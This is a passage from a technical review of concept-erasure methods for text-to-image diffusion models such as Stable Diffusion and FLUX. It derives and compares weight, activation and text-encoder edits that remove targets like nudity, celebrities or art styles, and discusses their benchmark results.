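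The bracketed term is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed, and $\eta$ sets its strength. Suppose the frozen copy predicts 0.10 for one number in the latent without a prompt and 0.40 with the prompt "golf ball". With $\eta = 1$, the trained copy learns to predict $0.10 - 0.30 = -0.20$ for "golf ball".

When a user later generates an image, the sampler applies ordinary guidance on top of this. If the prediction for the empty prompt has not changed, a guidance scale of $s$ gives

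$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon^*_\varnothing - s\,\eta\,(\epsilon^*_c - \epsilon^*_\varnothing)$$

so the setting that used to strengthen the golf ball now strengthens the push away from it. At a scale of 3, the guided value in the example was 1.00 before training and is −0.80 afterwards.

ESD trains without photographs. It generates noisy latents by running the model on the target's name for part of the denoising process, and a frozen copy of the model supplies the values to learn. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi et al., 2026) reports that ESD takes about 0.7 hours to train.

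ESD has two main versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention weights, through which the prompt influences the denoiser. It mostly affects prompts that name the target, so it suits erasing an art style that users request by the artist's name. ESD-u trains the other weights in the denoiser, such as those of the convolution and self-attention layers. It can also suppress content that appears even when the prompt doesn't name it, as nudity often does, but it can change unrelated images more.

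Other fine-tuning methods use an anchor concept instead of reversed guidance. In the general form that Kim and Qi give, the model is trained so that its prediction for the target concept matches the original model's prediction for the anchor. ESD needs no anchor, but its objective has no term that protects retained concepts, so erasing one concept can also change features it shares with another, as with "golf ball" and "tennis ball".

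### Closed-form edits of keys and values

Cross-attention allows much faster edits because its keys $W_K e$ and values $W_V e$ are linear in the embedding $e$, so a formula gives the best new matrices without training. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) applies such a formula to every cross-attention layer.

UCE starts from three sets of embeddings. The columns of $C_1$ are the targets, those of $C_*$ are their anchors in the same order, and those of $C_0$ are the retained concepts. For a key or value matrix $W$, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, write the objective as

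$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|(W+\Delta)\,C_1 - W C_*\|^2 + \|\Delta\, C_0\|^2$$

The first term is small if "golf ball" now produces the output that "sphere" produced before the edit. The second is small if retained concepts produce nearly the same outputs as before. Writing $W'$ for $W+\Delta$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(W'C_1 - WC_*)\,C_1^{T} + (W'-W)\,C_0C_0^{T} = 0$$

and therefore

$$W' = W\,\big(C_*C_1^{T} + C_0C_0^{T}\big)\big(C_1C_1^{T} + C_0C_0^{T}\big)^{-1}$$

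The inverse exists only if the targets and retained concepts together span the embedding space. If they do not, adding a small multiple of the identity matrix inside both brackets makes the inverse exist. Everything to the right of $W$ comes from text embeddings, so the edited layer behaves as if the old matrix had received a modified embedding.

UCE has to compromise when the two terms conflict. As an extreme example, suppose each embedding is a single number, with $W = 1$, "golf ball" = 1, "sphere" = 0, and one retained concept, "tennis ball", = 0.5. The formula gives $W' = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2$. This moves the output for "golf ball" from 1 to 0.2, most of the way to "sphere", but also reduces the output for "tennis ball" from 0.5 to 0.1. With five retained concepts at 0.5, $W'$ is 0.56, so the edit damages the retained concepts less but also removes less of "golf ball".

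Real embeddings have 768 numbers, which leaves much more room to satisfy both terms, but each additional target uses up some of that room. Li and colleagues prove that the error on retained concepts has a lower bound above zero, and argue that these errors accumulate as targets are added. Later methods differ mainly in how they handle this problem or targets that survive the edit.

RECE repeats UCE's edit over several rounds. After each edit, it computes an embedding that still makes the edited model generate the target, then erases that embedding too. This removes more of the target than a single edit does, but each round changes the matrices further.

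MACE combines closed-form edits with training. It first edits the key and value matrices so that traces of the target in a prompt's other words no longer contribute to the picture. For each target, it then trains a LoRA module, a small weight change expressed as the product of two narrow matrices. It merges these modules with another closed-form step. The training uses sample images of the target, with masks showing where it appears.

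SPEED, the method of Li and colleagues, makes the error on retained concepts exactly zero, at least in principle. It restricts the edit to the null space of $C_0$, which consists of the directions in which no retained embedding has any component. If the columns of $\hat U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that space, then $P = \hat U\hat U^{T}$ projects onto it, and SPEED solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|(W+\Delta P)\,C_1 - W C_*\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2$$

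Because $P C_0 = 0$, the edit cannot change the output for any concept in $C_0$. The last term keeps the edit small.

For example, suppose all retained embeddings lie along the first of two coordinates and "golf ball" is $(0.8, 0.6)$. The edit can act only on the second coordinate, but the right weights can still move the output all the way to that of "sphere". If "golf ball" were $(0.99, 0.14)$, the same move would need weights more than four times as large. Those weights would also cause larger changes for any other concept with a component along the second coordinate.

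The null space shrinks as the list of retained concepts grows. Once those concepts span all 768 dimensions, no null space is left, so SPEED has to allow edits in directions in which they have small components. Li and colleagues therefore shorten the list to the concepts that an unconstrained edit would disturb more than average. They add copies of these concepts, altered slightly in directions to which $W$ hardly responds. They also hold fixed some vectors that every generation uses, such as the one for the token that opens each prompt.

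Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, argued that the problem lies in adding $\Delta$ to the matrix at all. Addition changes the lengths of the matrix's columns, their directions and the angles between them, all at once. They instead multiply $W$ by an orthogonal matrix $P$, which rotates all outputs of a layer together and preserves every length and angle:

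$$\min_{P^{T}P = I}\ \|PWC_1 - WC_*\|^2 + \|PWC_0 - WC_0\|^2$$

This classical problem has a known solution. Let the columns of $A = [WC_1, WC_0]$ be the current outputs and those of $B = [WC_*, WC_0]$ the desired ones. If $BA^{T}$ has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^{T}$, then $P = UV^{T}$ and the new matrix is $PW$. UCE's formula instead multiplies $W$ on the right, where the embedding enters.

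The case for rotation is based on a small experiment with pictures of a cat. Halving the size of the key and value weights hardly affected the cat, but applying the same small rotation to every column turned it into something else. Rotating each column separately ruined the images. Results from a single concept are weak evidence for a general rule about how a layer encodes meaning.

A rotation also cannot merge two concepts. If "golf ball" produces $(1, 0)$ and "sphere" produces $(0.8, 0.6)$, rotating the first onto the second moves "sphere" to $(0.28, 0.96)$, so the edit cannot map the target exactly onto its anchor without moving the anchor too. With many targets, the exact matches also conflict with one another. Sun, Yu and colleagues therefore replace the one-to-one matches with a looser condition that rotates the targets' outputs as a group away from directions perpendicular to the anchors'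 outputs. They acknowledge that the resulting images can fall between the target and the intended anchor.

Sun, Yu and colleagues compared these methods by erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then used an automatic detector to look for the erased celebrities and 100 others in the generated images.

| Method | Editing time | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
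|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| ESD | 1,800 s | 18.8% | 24.2% |
| UCE | 2.1 s | 58.7% | 76.8% |
| RECE | 25 s | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| MACE | 1,800 s | 8.0% | 91.6% |
| SPEED | 5.0 s | 5.2% | 92.7% |
| Orthogonal Concept Erasure | 4.3 s | 3.4% | 94.4% |

UCE collapses only when it has to erase many concepts. When it erased ten celebrities, it left only 2.5 per cent of them recognisable and kept 90.9 per cent of the others. RECE left none of the targets recognisable, but did so by damaging almost everything else.

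The results for SPEED and Orthogonal Concept Erasure are too close to establish which is better, particularly since the developers of Orthogonal Concept Erasure ran the test. They attribute part of their method's advantage to the looser condition. With exact one-to-one matches, it left 7.6 per cent of the erased celebrities recognisable, slightly worse than SPEED. The time reported for SPEED also excludes the preparation of its retained set.

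Recognition rates can also mislead because a picture without a face counts as a successful erasure. In a separate test with up to ten celebrities, Farashah and colleagues found a detectable face in only 66 to 74 per cent of ESD's images of erased people. For UCE the share was above 98 per cent, so its low recognition rates reflect a change of identity.

UCE, RECE, SPEED and Orthogonal Concept Erasure compute their edits from text embeddings, while CASE (Moon et al.) takes its directions from recorded cross-attention activations.

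### Editing activations during generation

A program can also change the vectors that pass between layers without changing any weights. Three recent methods do this in different places and vary in how much they depend on the picture as well as the prompt.

AdaVD, which Wang, Li and colleagues published in 2024, works on the values in cross-attention. For each token's value $v$, it finds the part that points along the target's value $v_c$ and subtracts some or all of it:

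$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{v \cdot v_c}{\|v_c\|^2}\,v_c$$

The factor $\delta$ is larger for tokens that resemble the target, so "ball" in "golf ball" loses more than "grass" does. The keys don't change, so the word still affects the same region of the picture, but what it contributes there is different.

AdaVD intervenes inside the model but uses only information from text, because the prompt alone determines the cross-attention values in Stable Diffusion. It resembles SAFREE's projection of the prompt embedding, except that AdaVD projects separately in every layer, after that layer's matrix has transformed the embedding.

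In *ActErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that preparation means running the target's name through the model, which takes 0.3 seconds. Generating 1,000 images then took 1,150 seconds, compared with 700 to 800 seconds for two models with edited weights.

The same paper reports very poor results for AdaVD, which left 582 of 665 detections of exposed body parts and raised FID from 17 to 163. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's own object tests, in which AdaVD left most other objects fully recognisable. The paper presents a competing method, and its figures may reflect a faulty setup as much as AdaVD itself.

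SAeUron reads activations that depend on the picture as well. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained sparse autoencoders on the output of two cross-attention blocks in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They picked the blocks by removing each one in turn. Without one of them objects fell apart, and without the other the style almost disappeared. Each block produces a grid of 16 by 16 positions, with a vector $x$ of 1,280 numbers at each position. The autoencoder converts this vector into 20,480 features, keeps about 32 of them active, and reconstructs the vector from those:

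$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

To find the features for "golf ball", for example, the program records each feature's average activation on prompts with golf balls and on prompts without them. It divides each average by the total over all features, so that features that respond to everything do not dominate, then subtracts the result for prompts without golf balls from the result for prompts with them. It selects the features with the largest differences to represent the concept. The program repeats this for every denoising step, because a feature can matter in early steps but not in late ones. One feature was enough for each art style, and objects needed 1.9 on average.

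During generation, the method runs the autoencoder at every position and step. Where a selected feature $f_i$ is more active than its average over all concepts, the program replaces it with

$$f_i \leftarrow \gamma\,\mu_i\,f_i, \qquad \gamma < 0$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activation on prompts with the target. It then decodes the features and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that its errors do not affect the picture.

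If a golf-ball feature has an activation of 2.0 at one position, $\mu_i$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is −1, the new activation is −1.6. Setting the feature to zero would only remove its contribution, whereas a negative value pushes the vector in the opposite direction, at the risk of visible artefacts. Cywiński and Deja used −1 for all styles but had to tune $\gamma$ for each object, with values down to −30.

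The method's main drawback is its need for training data. Cywiński and Deja used 81,600 prompts covering 20 objects and 50 styles. With 50 steps and 256 positions per image, that comes to about a billion vectors per block, or 2.7 terabytes at the precision they used. Training the two autoencoders took 28 and 59 hours on one graphics card, and the method slows generation by about 10 per cent. However, one autoencoder can serve many targets without retraining for each.

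On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of styles and objects, 96.8 per cent of images no longer showed the erased style, and other styles remained recognisable in 98.7 per cent of cases. For objects, the figures were 84.2 and 90.1 per cent. The autoencoders had learned from the same styles and objects that the benchmark tests. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on only half of the styles, erasure succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time for those styles but only 51 per cent of the time for the rest.

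ActErase needs far less preparation. It acts on the feed-forward layers, which follow attention and process each position separately by expanding its vector, applying a nonlinear function and shrinking it again. Sun, Zhong and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write ten prompts containing the target and a harmless version of each. ActErase runs both sets through the model and scores each activation's importance based on its size and the size of the weights that use it.

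With $I_t$ for the score on target prompts and $I_s$ for the score on harmless ones, it builds a mask of ones and zeros and replaces the activations that the mask selects:

$$M = (I_s \ge \tau)\ \text{and}\ (I_s < I_t), \qquad x' = M \odot x_{avg} + (1-M)\odot x$$

Here $x_{avg}$ is the average activation on harmless prompts. The method therefore substitutes stored values from another run, where AdaVD and SAeUron subtract or reverse part of the current activation. (According to the formula, a higher $\tau$ would select fewer activations, but the paper's explanation and results describe a setting at which higher values replace more.)

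On the 4,703 prompts collected by Schramowski and colleagues, ActErase reduced the exposed body parts found by a detector from 665 to 6. Applying the same procedure to cross-attention activations instead of feed-forward ones left 206. Concepts may be easier to isolate in feed-forward layers, but Sun, Zhong and colleagues used the same settings for both and did not tune them for cross-attention. The mask is essential, because replacing all the activations also removed nudity but raised FID from 17 to 85.

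The mask is the same for every prompt, so it also removes activations for harmless ones. Erasing golf balls reduced how often a classifier recognised them to 3.5 per cent of the earlier rate, but it also reduced recognition of nine other objects to 63 per cent. When Sun, Zhong and colleagues erased several kinds of unsafe content at once, the model almost stopped drawing people.

### Editing the text encoder

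Editing the text encoder's weights is the borderline case, because it changes the system's internals but only the denoiser's input. If $\tau$ is the encoder and $G$ the rest of the model, the system maps a prompt $p$ to $G(\tau(p))$, and the edit replaces only $\tau$. The edit changes which embedding each prompt produces, so the original denoiser could produce any of the edited system's pictures if given the same embedding.

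The main difficulty is changing the encoder's output for the target without disturbing other words. Earlier research traced visual attributes to the encoder's first block, where the Diff-Q method edits one matrix. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* tested a harsher version, which pushes the first block's output for the target in random directions. The share of images with nudity fell from 24.8 to 0.75 per cent, but the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.0 to 18.7, meaning the images hardly matched their prompts any more. The early layers represent basic features that many concepts share.

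The paper's own method, High-Level Representation Misdirection or HiRM, separates the place where it changes weights from the place where it measures success. It updates only the first block, but computes the loss from the output of the last one, where the encoder has combined those features into complete meanings:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t^{(L)} - c\,r_t\big\|^2$$

Here $h_t^{(L)}$ is the last block's vector for token $t$ in a prompt with the target, $r_t$ is the direction in which to push that vector, $c$ sets the strength of the push, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The training signal passes back through the frozen blocks, so the first block learns changes that produce the desired effect in the last block.

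The HiRM-R version uses a random $r_t$, while HiRM-S uses the embedding of a broader concept, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". Nudity has no obvious broader concept, so HiRM-S takes the embedding of a nudity prompt and subtracts the difference between prompts with and without nudity, much as embedding arithmetic does.

HiRM trains only on prompts that contain the target, with no list of retained concepts, and needs 1.6 gigabytes of graphics memory. On UnlearnCanvas, HiRM-S had an erasure rate of 96.2 per cent for both styles and objects, while 92.7 per cent of other styles and 97.8 per cent of other objects remained recognisable. It did clearly better than SAeUron on objects on the same benchmark, but was worse at preserving other styles. An edit that affects the denoiser only through its conditioning can therefore compete with one that uses the partly denoised image.

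HiRM can also be combined with edits to the denoiser. One model paired a text encoder edited to suppress nudity with a denoiser from which SPEED had erased 50 celebrities. It suppressed both nudity and the erased celebrities, but recognition of other celebrities fell from 88.5 to 79.3 per cent.

Farashah and colleagues' method, Text Encoder Alignment or TEA, does not specify where the target's embedding should go. It only requires that the embedding become indistinguishable from that of harmless text. A language model writes prompts with the target, such as "a golf ball on grass", and five harmless counterparts for each, such as "a ball on grass". A small second network, the discriminator $D$, then learns to tell from a single token's vector which kind of prompt it came from, while the encoder learns to fool it:

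$$L_{enc} = \lambda_{adv}\,\big\langle -\log\big(1 - D(h_t^{c})\big)\big\rangle + \lambda_{pres}\,\big\langle 1 - \cos\big(h_t^{a},\, h_t^{a,\text{orig}}\big)\big\rangle$$

The brackets are averages over tokens, $D$ is the estimated probability that a token comes from a prompt with the target, $c$ marks prompts with the target, and $a$ marks harmless prompts. The second term keeps the vectors of harmless prompts close to those the original encoder produces. TEA acts on all the words in a prompt because the encoder spreads information between them.

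Farashah and colleagues support this approach with a bound. If $R_c$ and $R_a$ are the rates at which target prompts and harmless prompts produce the target, then

$$R_c \le R_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal H}$$

where $d_{\mathcal H}$ is twice the largest difference that any classifier from a sufficiently rich family can find between the two sets of embeddings. Suppose harmless prompts produce a golf ball 1 per cent of the time and the best classifier flags 60 per cent of target prompts but 40 per cent of harmless ones. Then $d_{\mathcal H}$ is 0.4, and target prompts produce a golf ball at most 21 per cent of the time. The bound concerns the average over a particular distribution of prompts. It promises nothing about an unusual prompt that the distribution does not include.

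Training TEA to erase nudity took about five seconds and used 250 prompt pairs. On the same 4,703 prompts that Sun, Zhong and colleagues used, TEA left 8 detections of exposed body parts and ActErase left 6. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell by 0.7 points for TEA and by 1.0 for ActErase. The two papers started from slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion, but editing the encoder and replacing activations performed about equally well on ordinary prompts. When TEA erased ten celebrities, recognition of them fell below 1 per cent, and recognition of other celebrities fell from 89.8 to 82.6 per cent.

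Both methods depend on which encoders an image model uses. The first FLUX takes a list of token vectors from T5 but only a single summary vector from CLIP. HiRM edits only CLIP, and when the edited encoder was transferred to FLUX, the nudity rate on ordinary user prompts fell only from 4.5 to 3.2 per cent. Farashah and colleagues edited both kinds of encoder in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and transferred them together to FLUX. On three sets of adversarial prompts, the share of images that a detector flagged for nudity fell from 66 to 25 per cent, and some of the images still flagged showed clothed people.

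### Data, preparation and persistence

The table lists what each method needs to erase a concept and whether copying the model's weight files also copies the change. The times come from different hardware and targets, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Method | Data | Preparation | Persists in copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | The target's name | About 0.7 hours | Yes |
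| UCE | Names of targets, anchors and retained concepts | About 2 seconds | Yes |
| RECE | As for UCE | 6 seconds for ten celebrities | Yes |
| MACE | Names, and sample images of the targets | 200 seconds for ten celebrities | Yes |
| SPEED | As for UCE | 3.8 seconds for ten celebrities, plus preparing the retained set | Yes |
| Orthogonal Concept Erasure | As for UCE, plus general captions | 3.2 seconds for ten celebrities, plus 3 seconds once | Yes |
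| AdaVD | The target's name | 0.3 seconds | No |
| SAeUron | Tens of thousands of prompts | 28 and 59 hours for two autoencoders, plus recording activations | No |
| ActErase | Ten pairs of prompts | 293 seconds | No |
| HiRM | Prompts containing the target | 15 to 50 training passes over the prompts | Yes, in the text encoder |
| TEA | 250 pairs of prompts | 5 seconds | Yes, in the text encoder |

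Li and colleagues call methods that leave the weights unchanged fragile in open-source settings. SAeUron's autoencoders and ActErase's stored activations, for instance, are separate from the model's weight files. This separation lets a company that runs the model on its own servers switch an erasure on for some users and off for others without keeping several copies of the model.

An edit to the text encoder lasts only as long as that encoder is used with the denoiser, which the edit leaves unchanged. ESD and the closed-form methods edit the denoiser, but the closed-form methods edit only its key and value matrices, not the layers that turn those keys and values into a picture of a golf ball.

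## What linear algebra says about the two kinds of edit

UCE rewrites weights inside the denoiser, so by location it is an internal intervention, but its formula shows that the edit has the same effect as changing the prompt's embedding and leaving the denoiser unchanged. The same algebra explains why closed-form edits disturb concepts they should protect.

### A weight edit that equals an embedding edit

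UCE can aim for almost any output from a key or value matrix. In practice, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, always obtain the desired output by passing some other embedding through the original matrix, here written $W_0$. To erase a painter, they use $W_0c_*$, where $c_*$ is the embedding of a word such as "art". To tone down nudity, they use the embedding of an empty prompt. To vary the people in pictures of doctors, they add multiples of attribute embeddings to the embedding of "doctor". That is why $W_0$ stands alone at the left of UCE's formula. With $M$ for everything to its right, the formula reads

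$$W' = W_0 M, \qquad M = \big(C_*C_1^{T} + C_0C_0^{T}\big)\big(C_1C_1^{T} + C_0C_0^{T}\big)^{-1}$$

As before, $C_1$ holds the targets, $C_*$ their anchors and $C_0$ the retained concepts. $M$ depends only on text embeddings, so the same $M$ applies to both keys and values in all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The paper does not draw the conclusion, but it follows from the formula. For a prompt with embedding $e$, an edited layer computes the keys $W_KMe$ and the values $W_VMe$, with $W_K$ and $W_V$ for the original matrices. The original layer would compute exactly the same from the embedding $Me$. Since the denoiser receives the text in no other way,

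$$\epsilon_{\text{edited}}(z_t, t, e) = \epsilon_{\text{original}}(z_t, t, Me)$$

at every step, and the same starting noise leads to the same picture. One could therefore reproduce every image of the edited model by multiplying each token's vector by a single 768 by 768 matrix after the text encoder has finished. Guidance also uses an empty or negative prompt, so $M$ has to multiply that embedding too.

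The equivalence still holds if one adds a multiple of the identity matrix to both brackets so that the inverse exists. A second edit on top of the first gives $W_0M_1M_2$, which is equivalent to applying the single matrix $M_1M_2$ to the embedding before $W_0$.

*TRACE* (2025) proves a special case. If an edit gives a concept's token the same keys and values as a neutral token, in every layer and at every step, then the denoising process matches a run of the unedited model on the neutral prompt. The keys and values of the other tokens must also match, and they rarely do when the prompt is retyped. Replacing "golf ball" with "sphere" in "a golf ball on grass" also changes the vector for "grass", because the text encoder mixes information between tokens.

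A UCE edit removes nothing from what the denoiser can draw, whether it changes the weights or the embedding. $M$ is invertible except in special cases, so the edit only changes which embeddings produce golf balls.

Many other weight edits have no equivalent change of embedding. Orthogonal Concept Erasure, the method of Sun and colleagues, multiplies each matrix on the output side by a rotation $P$ that depends on that matrix. Imitating this through the embedding would require a single $M$ with $W_0M = PW_0$ for all 32 key and value matrices, and in general none exists. Fine-tuning that changes convolution or self-attention layers is even less like a change of embedding.

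The derivation also requires text to enter the denoiser only through keys and values that are linear in $e$. FLUX.1 does not meet this condition. *SHIFT* (2026) describes how the prompt's summary vector also controls normalisation and gating inside the network's blocks, and how the text vectors interact with the image through joint attention. So no fixed change to $e$ can reproduce an edit to a text-key matrix deep in the network.

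Even these models have a point where none of the text contains image information yet. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) note that Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity (which builds an image piece by piece instead of denoising it) all pass the text through a small layer before the main network. They replace that layer with a transcoder, a small network that reproduces the layer's output from sparse features, and disable the features for the target concept. They class the method as internal because the change is part of the model's weights and swapping the text encoder does not undo it, but its effect is to filter the conditioning.

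### Why retained concepts move

UCE's objective balances erasing the target against preserving the retained concepts. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, worked out what this balance costs when there is one target $c$ with the desired output $v^*$. Let $N = cc^{T} + C_0C_0^{T}$. Subtracting $W_0$ from UCE's solution leaves

$$\Delta W = (v^* - W_0c)\,c^{T}N^{-1}$$

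For any concept $p$, the change in output is $\Delta W p = (v^* - W_0c)(c^{T}N^{-1}p)$. The second bracket is a single number. Every concept therefore moves along the same line, the one from the target's old output to the desired output, and concepts differ only in how far they move and which way. Dividing one shift by the other gives

$$\frac{\|\Delta W p\|}{\|\Delta W c\|} = \frac{|c^{T}N^{-1}p|}{c^{T}N^{-1}c}$$

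Zhang and colleagues state this as a theorem. If $c^{T}N^{-1}p$ is at least $\lambda$ times $c^{T}N^{-1}c$ for some positive $\lambda$, then $p$ moves at least $\lambda$ times as far as the target. The ratio doesn't depend on $W_0$ or $v^*$, so it is the same in every layer, and a better anchor cannot improve it unless the list of retained concepts also changes.

An invented example in two dimensions shows the size of the effect. Let $W_0$ be the identity matrix, so that outputs equal embeddings. The target, "golf ball", is $c = (1, 0)$ and its anchor, "sphere", is $(0, 1)$. The retained concepts are "sphere" itself, $p_1 = (0, 1)$, and "tennis ball", $p_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. Then

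$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 1.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.36 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c^{T}N^{-1} = (0.68,\ -0.24)$$

The table shows where UCE moves each concept, and what happens if the edit instead keeps $p_1$ exactly fixed and ignores $p_2$.

| Concept | Before | UCE | $p_1$ held fixed, $p_2$ ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Golf ball" (target) | (1, 0) | (0.32, 0.68) | (0, 1) |
| "Sphere" ($p_1$) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 0.76) | (0, 1) |
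| "Tennis ball" ($p_2$) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.4, 1.0) | (0, 1.4) |

UCE moves the target only about two thirds of the way to its anchor. It also moves "tennis ball" 59 per cent as far as the target, even though "tennis ball" is on the retained list. "Sphere" is perpendicular to the target, but it moves 35 per cent as far as the target, in the opposite direction, because "tennis ball" overlaps with both. The plain angle between two embeddings is therefore a poor guide to whether editing one will disturb the other.

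With $p_1$ held fixed, the target reaches its anchor exactly. "Tennis ball" is now unprotected and shifts twice as far as it did under UCE. If the edit had to hold both retained concepts fixed, it could not change anything, because the two concepts span the plane.

Tests by Gandikota and colleagues are consistent with this analysis. When they erased ten artists, they had to put at least 500 others on the retained list before artists on neither list were almost unchanged. They also took 1,000 artists, erased some and retained the rest. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.3 in the original model to 30.1 with 100 artists erased and 21.1 with 500 erased. With 500 erased, FID had also risen from 14.5 to 72.4. A thousand embeddings cannot all be linearly independent in 768 dimensions, and mapping hundreds of them to a generic word such as "art" probably leaves too few directions for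 everything else.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) addresses this problem by changing the direction of the edit. It removes the target from cross-attention values along a direction computed from the covariance of retained concepts, which gives less weight to the components those concepts depend on.

### Double projections

Zhang and colleagues' own method replaces UCE's compromise with a strict rule that the output for a retained concept must not change. SPEED imposes the same kind of null-space constraint. Double projections adds a step to choose the anchor before imposing this constraint.

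The first projection starts from a set of safe concepts, whose embeddings are the columns of a matrix $S$. The anchor is the combination of safe concepts that lies closest to the target:

$$c_* = S(S^{T}S)^{+}S^{T}c$$

The plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, which works even when the safe concepts are not independent. If the target is $(1,1,1)$ and the safe concepts are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, the anchor is $(1,1,0)$. Its distance from the target is 1, compared with 1.41 for each safe concept alone. A closer anchor generally requires a smaller change to the weights.

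For the second projection, let the columns of $U_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the null space of the retained embeddings. Then $x = U_2^{T}c$ is the part of the target that lies outside the span of the retained concepts, and the edit is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W_0(c_* - c)\,x^{T}U_2^{T}}{\|x\|^2}$$

For a retained concept $p$, $U_2^{T}p$ is zero, so the output does not change. For the target, $x^{T}U_2^{T}c$ equals $\|x\|^2$, so the fraction cancels and the output becomes $W_0c_*$. The right-hand column of the table above shows the result of this formula when $p_1$ is the only retained concept.

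$W_0$ is again on the left, and Zhang and colleagues use one anchor and one retained list for all layers. The derivation for UCE therefore applies here too, and this weight edit equals a fixed linear change to the finished text embedding. Unlike the matrix for UCE, $M$ can lack an inverse. If the anchor is on the retained list, $M$ sends target and anchor to the same vector, so the keys and values lose one direction of the embedding space.

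The formula fails if $x$ is zero, and a short $x$ produces large weights, the same problem as in SPEED. For long lists, Zhang and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition to find the $k$ strongest directions among the retained embeddings, and protect only those. The error for a retained concept is then no longer zero, but it is at most $\|Z\|\,\sigma_{k+1}$, where $Z$ holds the coefficients of the edit and $\sigma_{k+1}$ is the strength of the strongest direction they left out.

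### Why the guarantee does not carry over to images

On Stable Diffusion, images of the retained concepts changed a little even with double projections. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to two causes, both in the text encoder.

The first is position, which a text encoder marks by adding a vector $q$ to each token. An edit that satisfies $\Delta W c = 0$ for "church" can still affect $c + q$, because $\Delta W q$ is generally not zero. A word can appear anywhere in the prompt, so protecting every combination of word and position is not feasible. This account is simplified, since CLIP adds the position vector at the encoder's input, and the sum then passes through all the encoder's layers before reaching cross-attention.

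The second reason is that the encoder mixes information between tokens, so the vector for "church" in "an image of a church" differs slightly from the one the edit protected.

Both problems disappear if the edit acts on the encoder's embedding layer, which supplies each token's vector before either step. There the token's representation becomes

$$z = (W_{emb} + \Delta W_{emb})\,c + q$$

and $\Delta W_{emb}\,c = 0$ leaves $z$ unchanged in every position. If all the tokens in a prompt have this protection, the encoder receives exactly what it received before, and so does everything after it. The guarantee is exact because the edit comes so early, in the text encoder and not in the denoiser.

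### Tests of double projections

Zhang and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, from three models. They measured how often an image classifier still recognised the erased object and how far its accuracy on the other nine fell. UCE and double projections used the same anchors, such as "sphere" for "golf ball". When there is only one safe concept, the double-projection method uses that concept as the anchor, so the first projection played no real part here and the results mainly test the null-space rule.

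| Model and place of the edit | Method | Erased object recognised | Drop for other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, attention | UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, attention | Double projections | 0.8% | 2.4 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, attention | UCE | 10.5% | 5.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, attention | Double projections | 0.7% | 1.8 points |
| FLUX, embedding layer | UCE | 23.9% | 2.2 points |
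| FLUX, embedding layer | Double projections | 1.0% | 0.6 points |

Before any edit, the classifier recognised the objects in about 86 per cent of images from both versions of Stable Diffusion and 90.6 per cent of images from FLUX. (The paper's text gives 23.9 per cent as UCE's drop for other objects on FLUX, but its table shows that this is the rate for erased objects. The ten separate results behind the 1.0 average 1.3.)

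The gap in erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is weak evidence about projections, because it comes almost entirely from two objects. Golf balls remained recognisable in 56 per cent of UCE's images, and cassette players in 12 per cent. UCE's published code edits only the last token of a phrase, so "golf ball" becomes something like "golf sphere", which still produces images that look like golf balls. For the other eight objects, the average share of images in which the object remained recognisable was 1.25 per cent with UCE and 0.75 per cent with double projections.

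The more convincing advantage of double projections is that they preserve other concepts better. When Zhang and colleagues had UCE edit every token, recognition of the erased cassette player fell to 2 per cent, the same as with double projections, but accuracy on the other objects dropped by 16.2 points with UCE and 3.3 with double projections. (The appendix attributes these figures to golf balls, but they match the main results for cassette players.) For art styles the two methods were close. Averaged over five painters, the score for the erased style was 14.5 per cent with UCE and 11.7 with double projections, and other styles lost 1.1 and 0.5 points respectively. Zhang and colleagues report about seven seconds of computing time for either method.

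A separate test on FLUX supports the first projection, though it had only one target, "church". The classifier still found a church in 12 per cent of images when "factory" was the sole anchor, but in 3 per cent when the safe space was built from "tower" and "factory". The drop for other objects also shrank, from 0.3 to 0.1 points.

The smaller drops on FLUX could come from editing the embedding layer or from the model itself, because the comparison changed both the model and the place of the edit. UCE also erased much less on FLUX than on Stable Diffusion. Separating the two explanations would require editing both places in the same model.

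Preservation on FLUX was not exact either. Zhang and colleagues compared images of the other objects before and after the edit using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference that is zero for identical images. LPIPS averaged 0.058 for double projections and 0.118 for UCE. If every token in those prompts had kept its vector, the same starting noise would have produced identical images. Perhaps some words in the prompts were not on the retained list, or the list was too long to protect in full.

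After erasing "cassette player" from FLUX, Zhang and colleagues tested seven more kinds of object, such as airliners and volleyballs. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points on average with UCE and by 0.4 with double projections. The paper is inconsistent about whether these objects were on the retained list, so this result may not show that the protection extends to unlisted concepts.

### Why arithmetic on the score has a better justification

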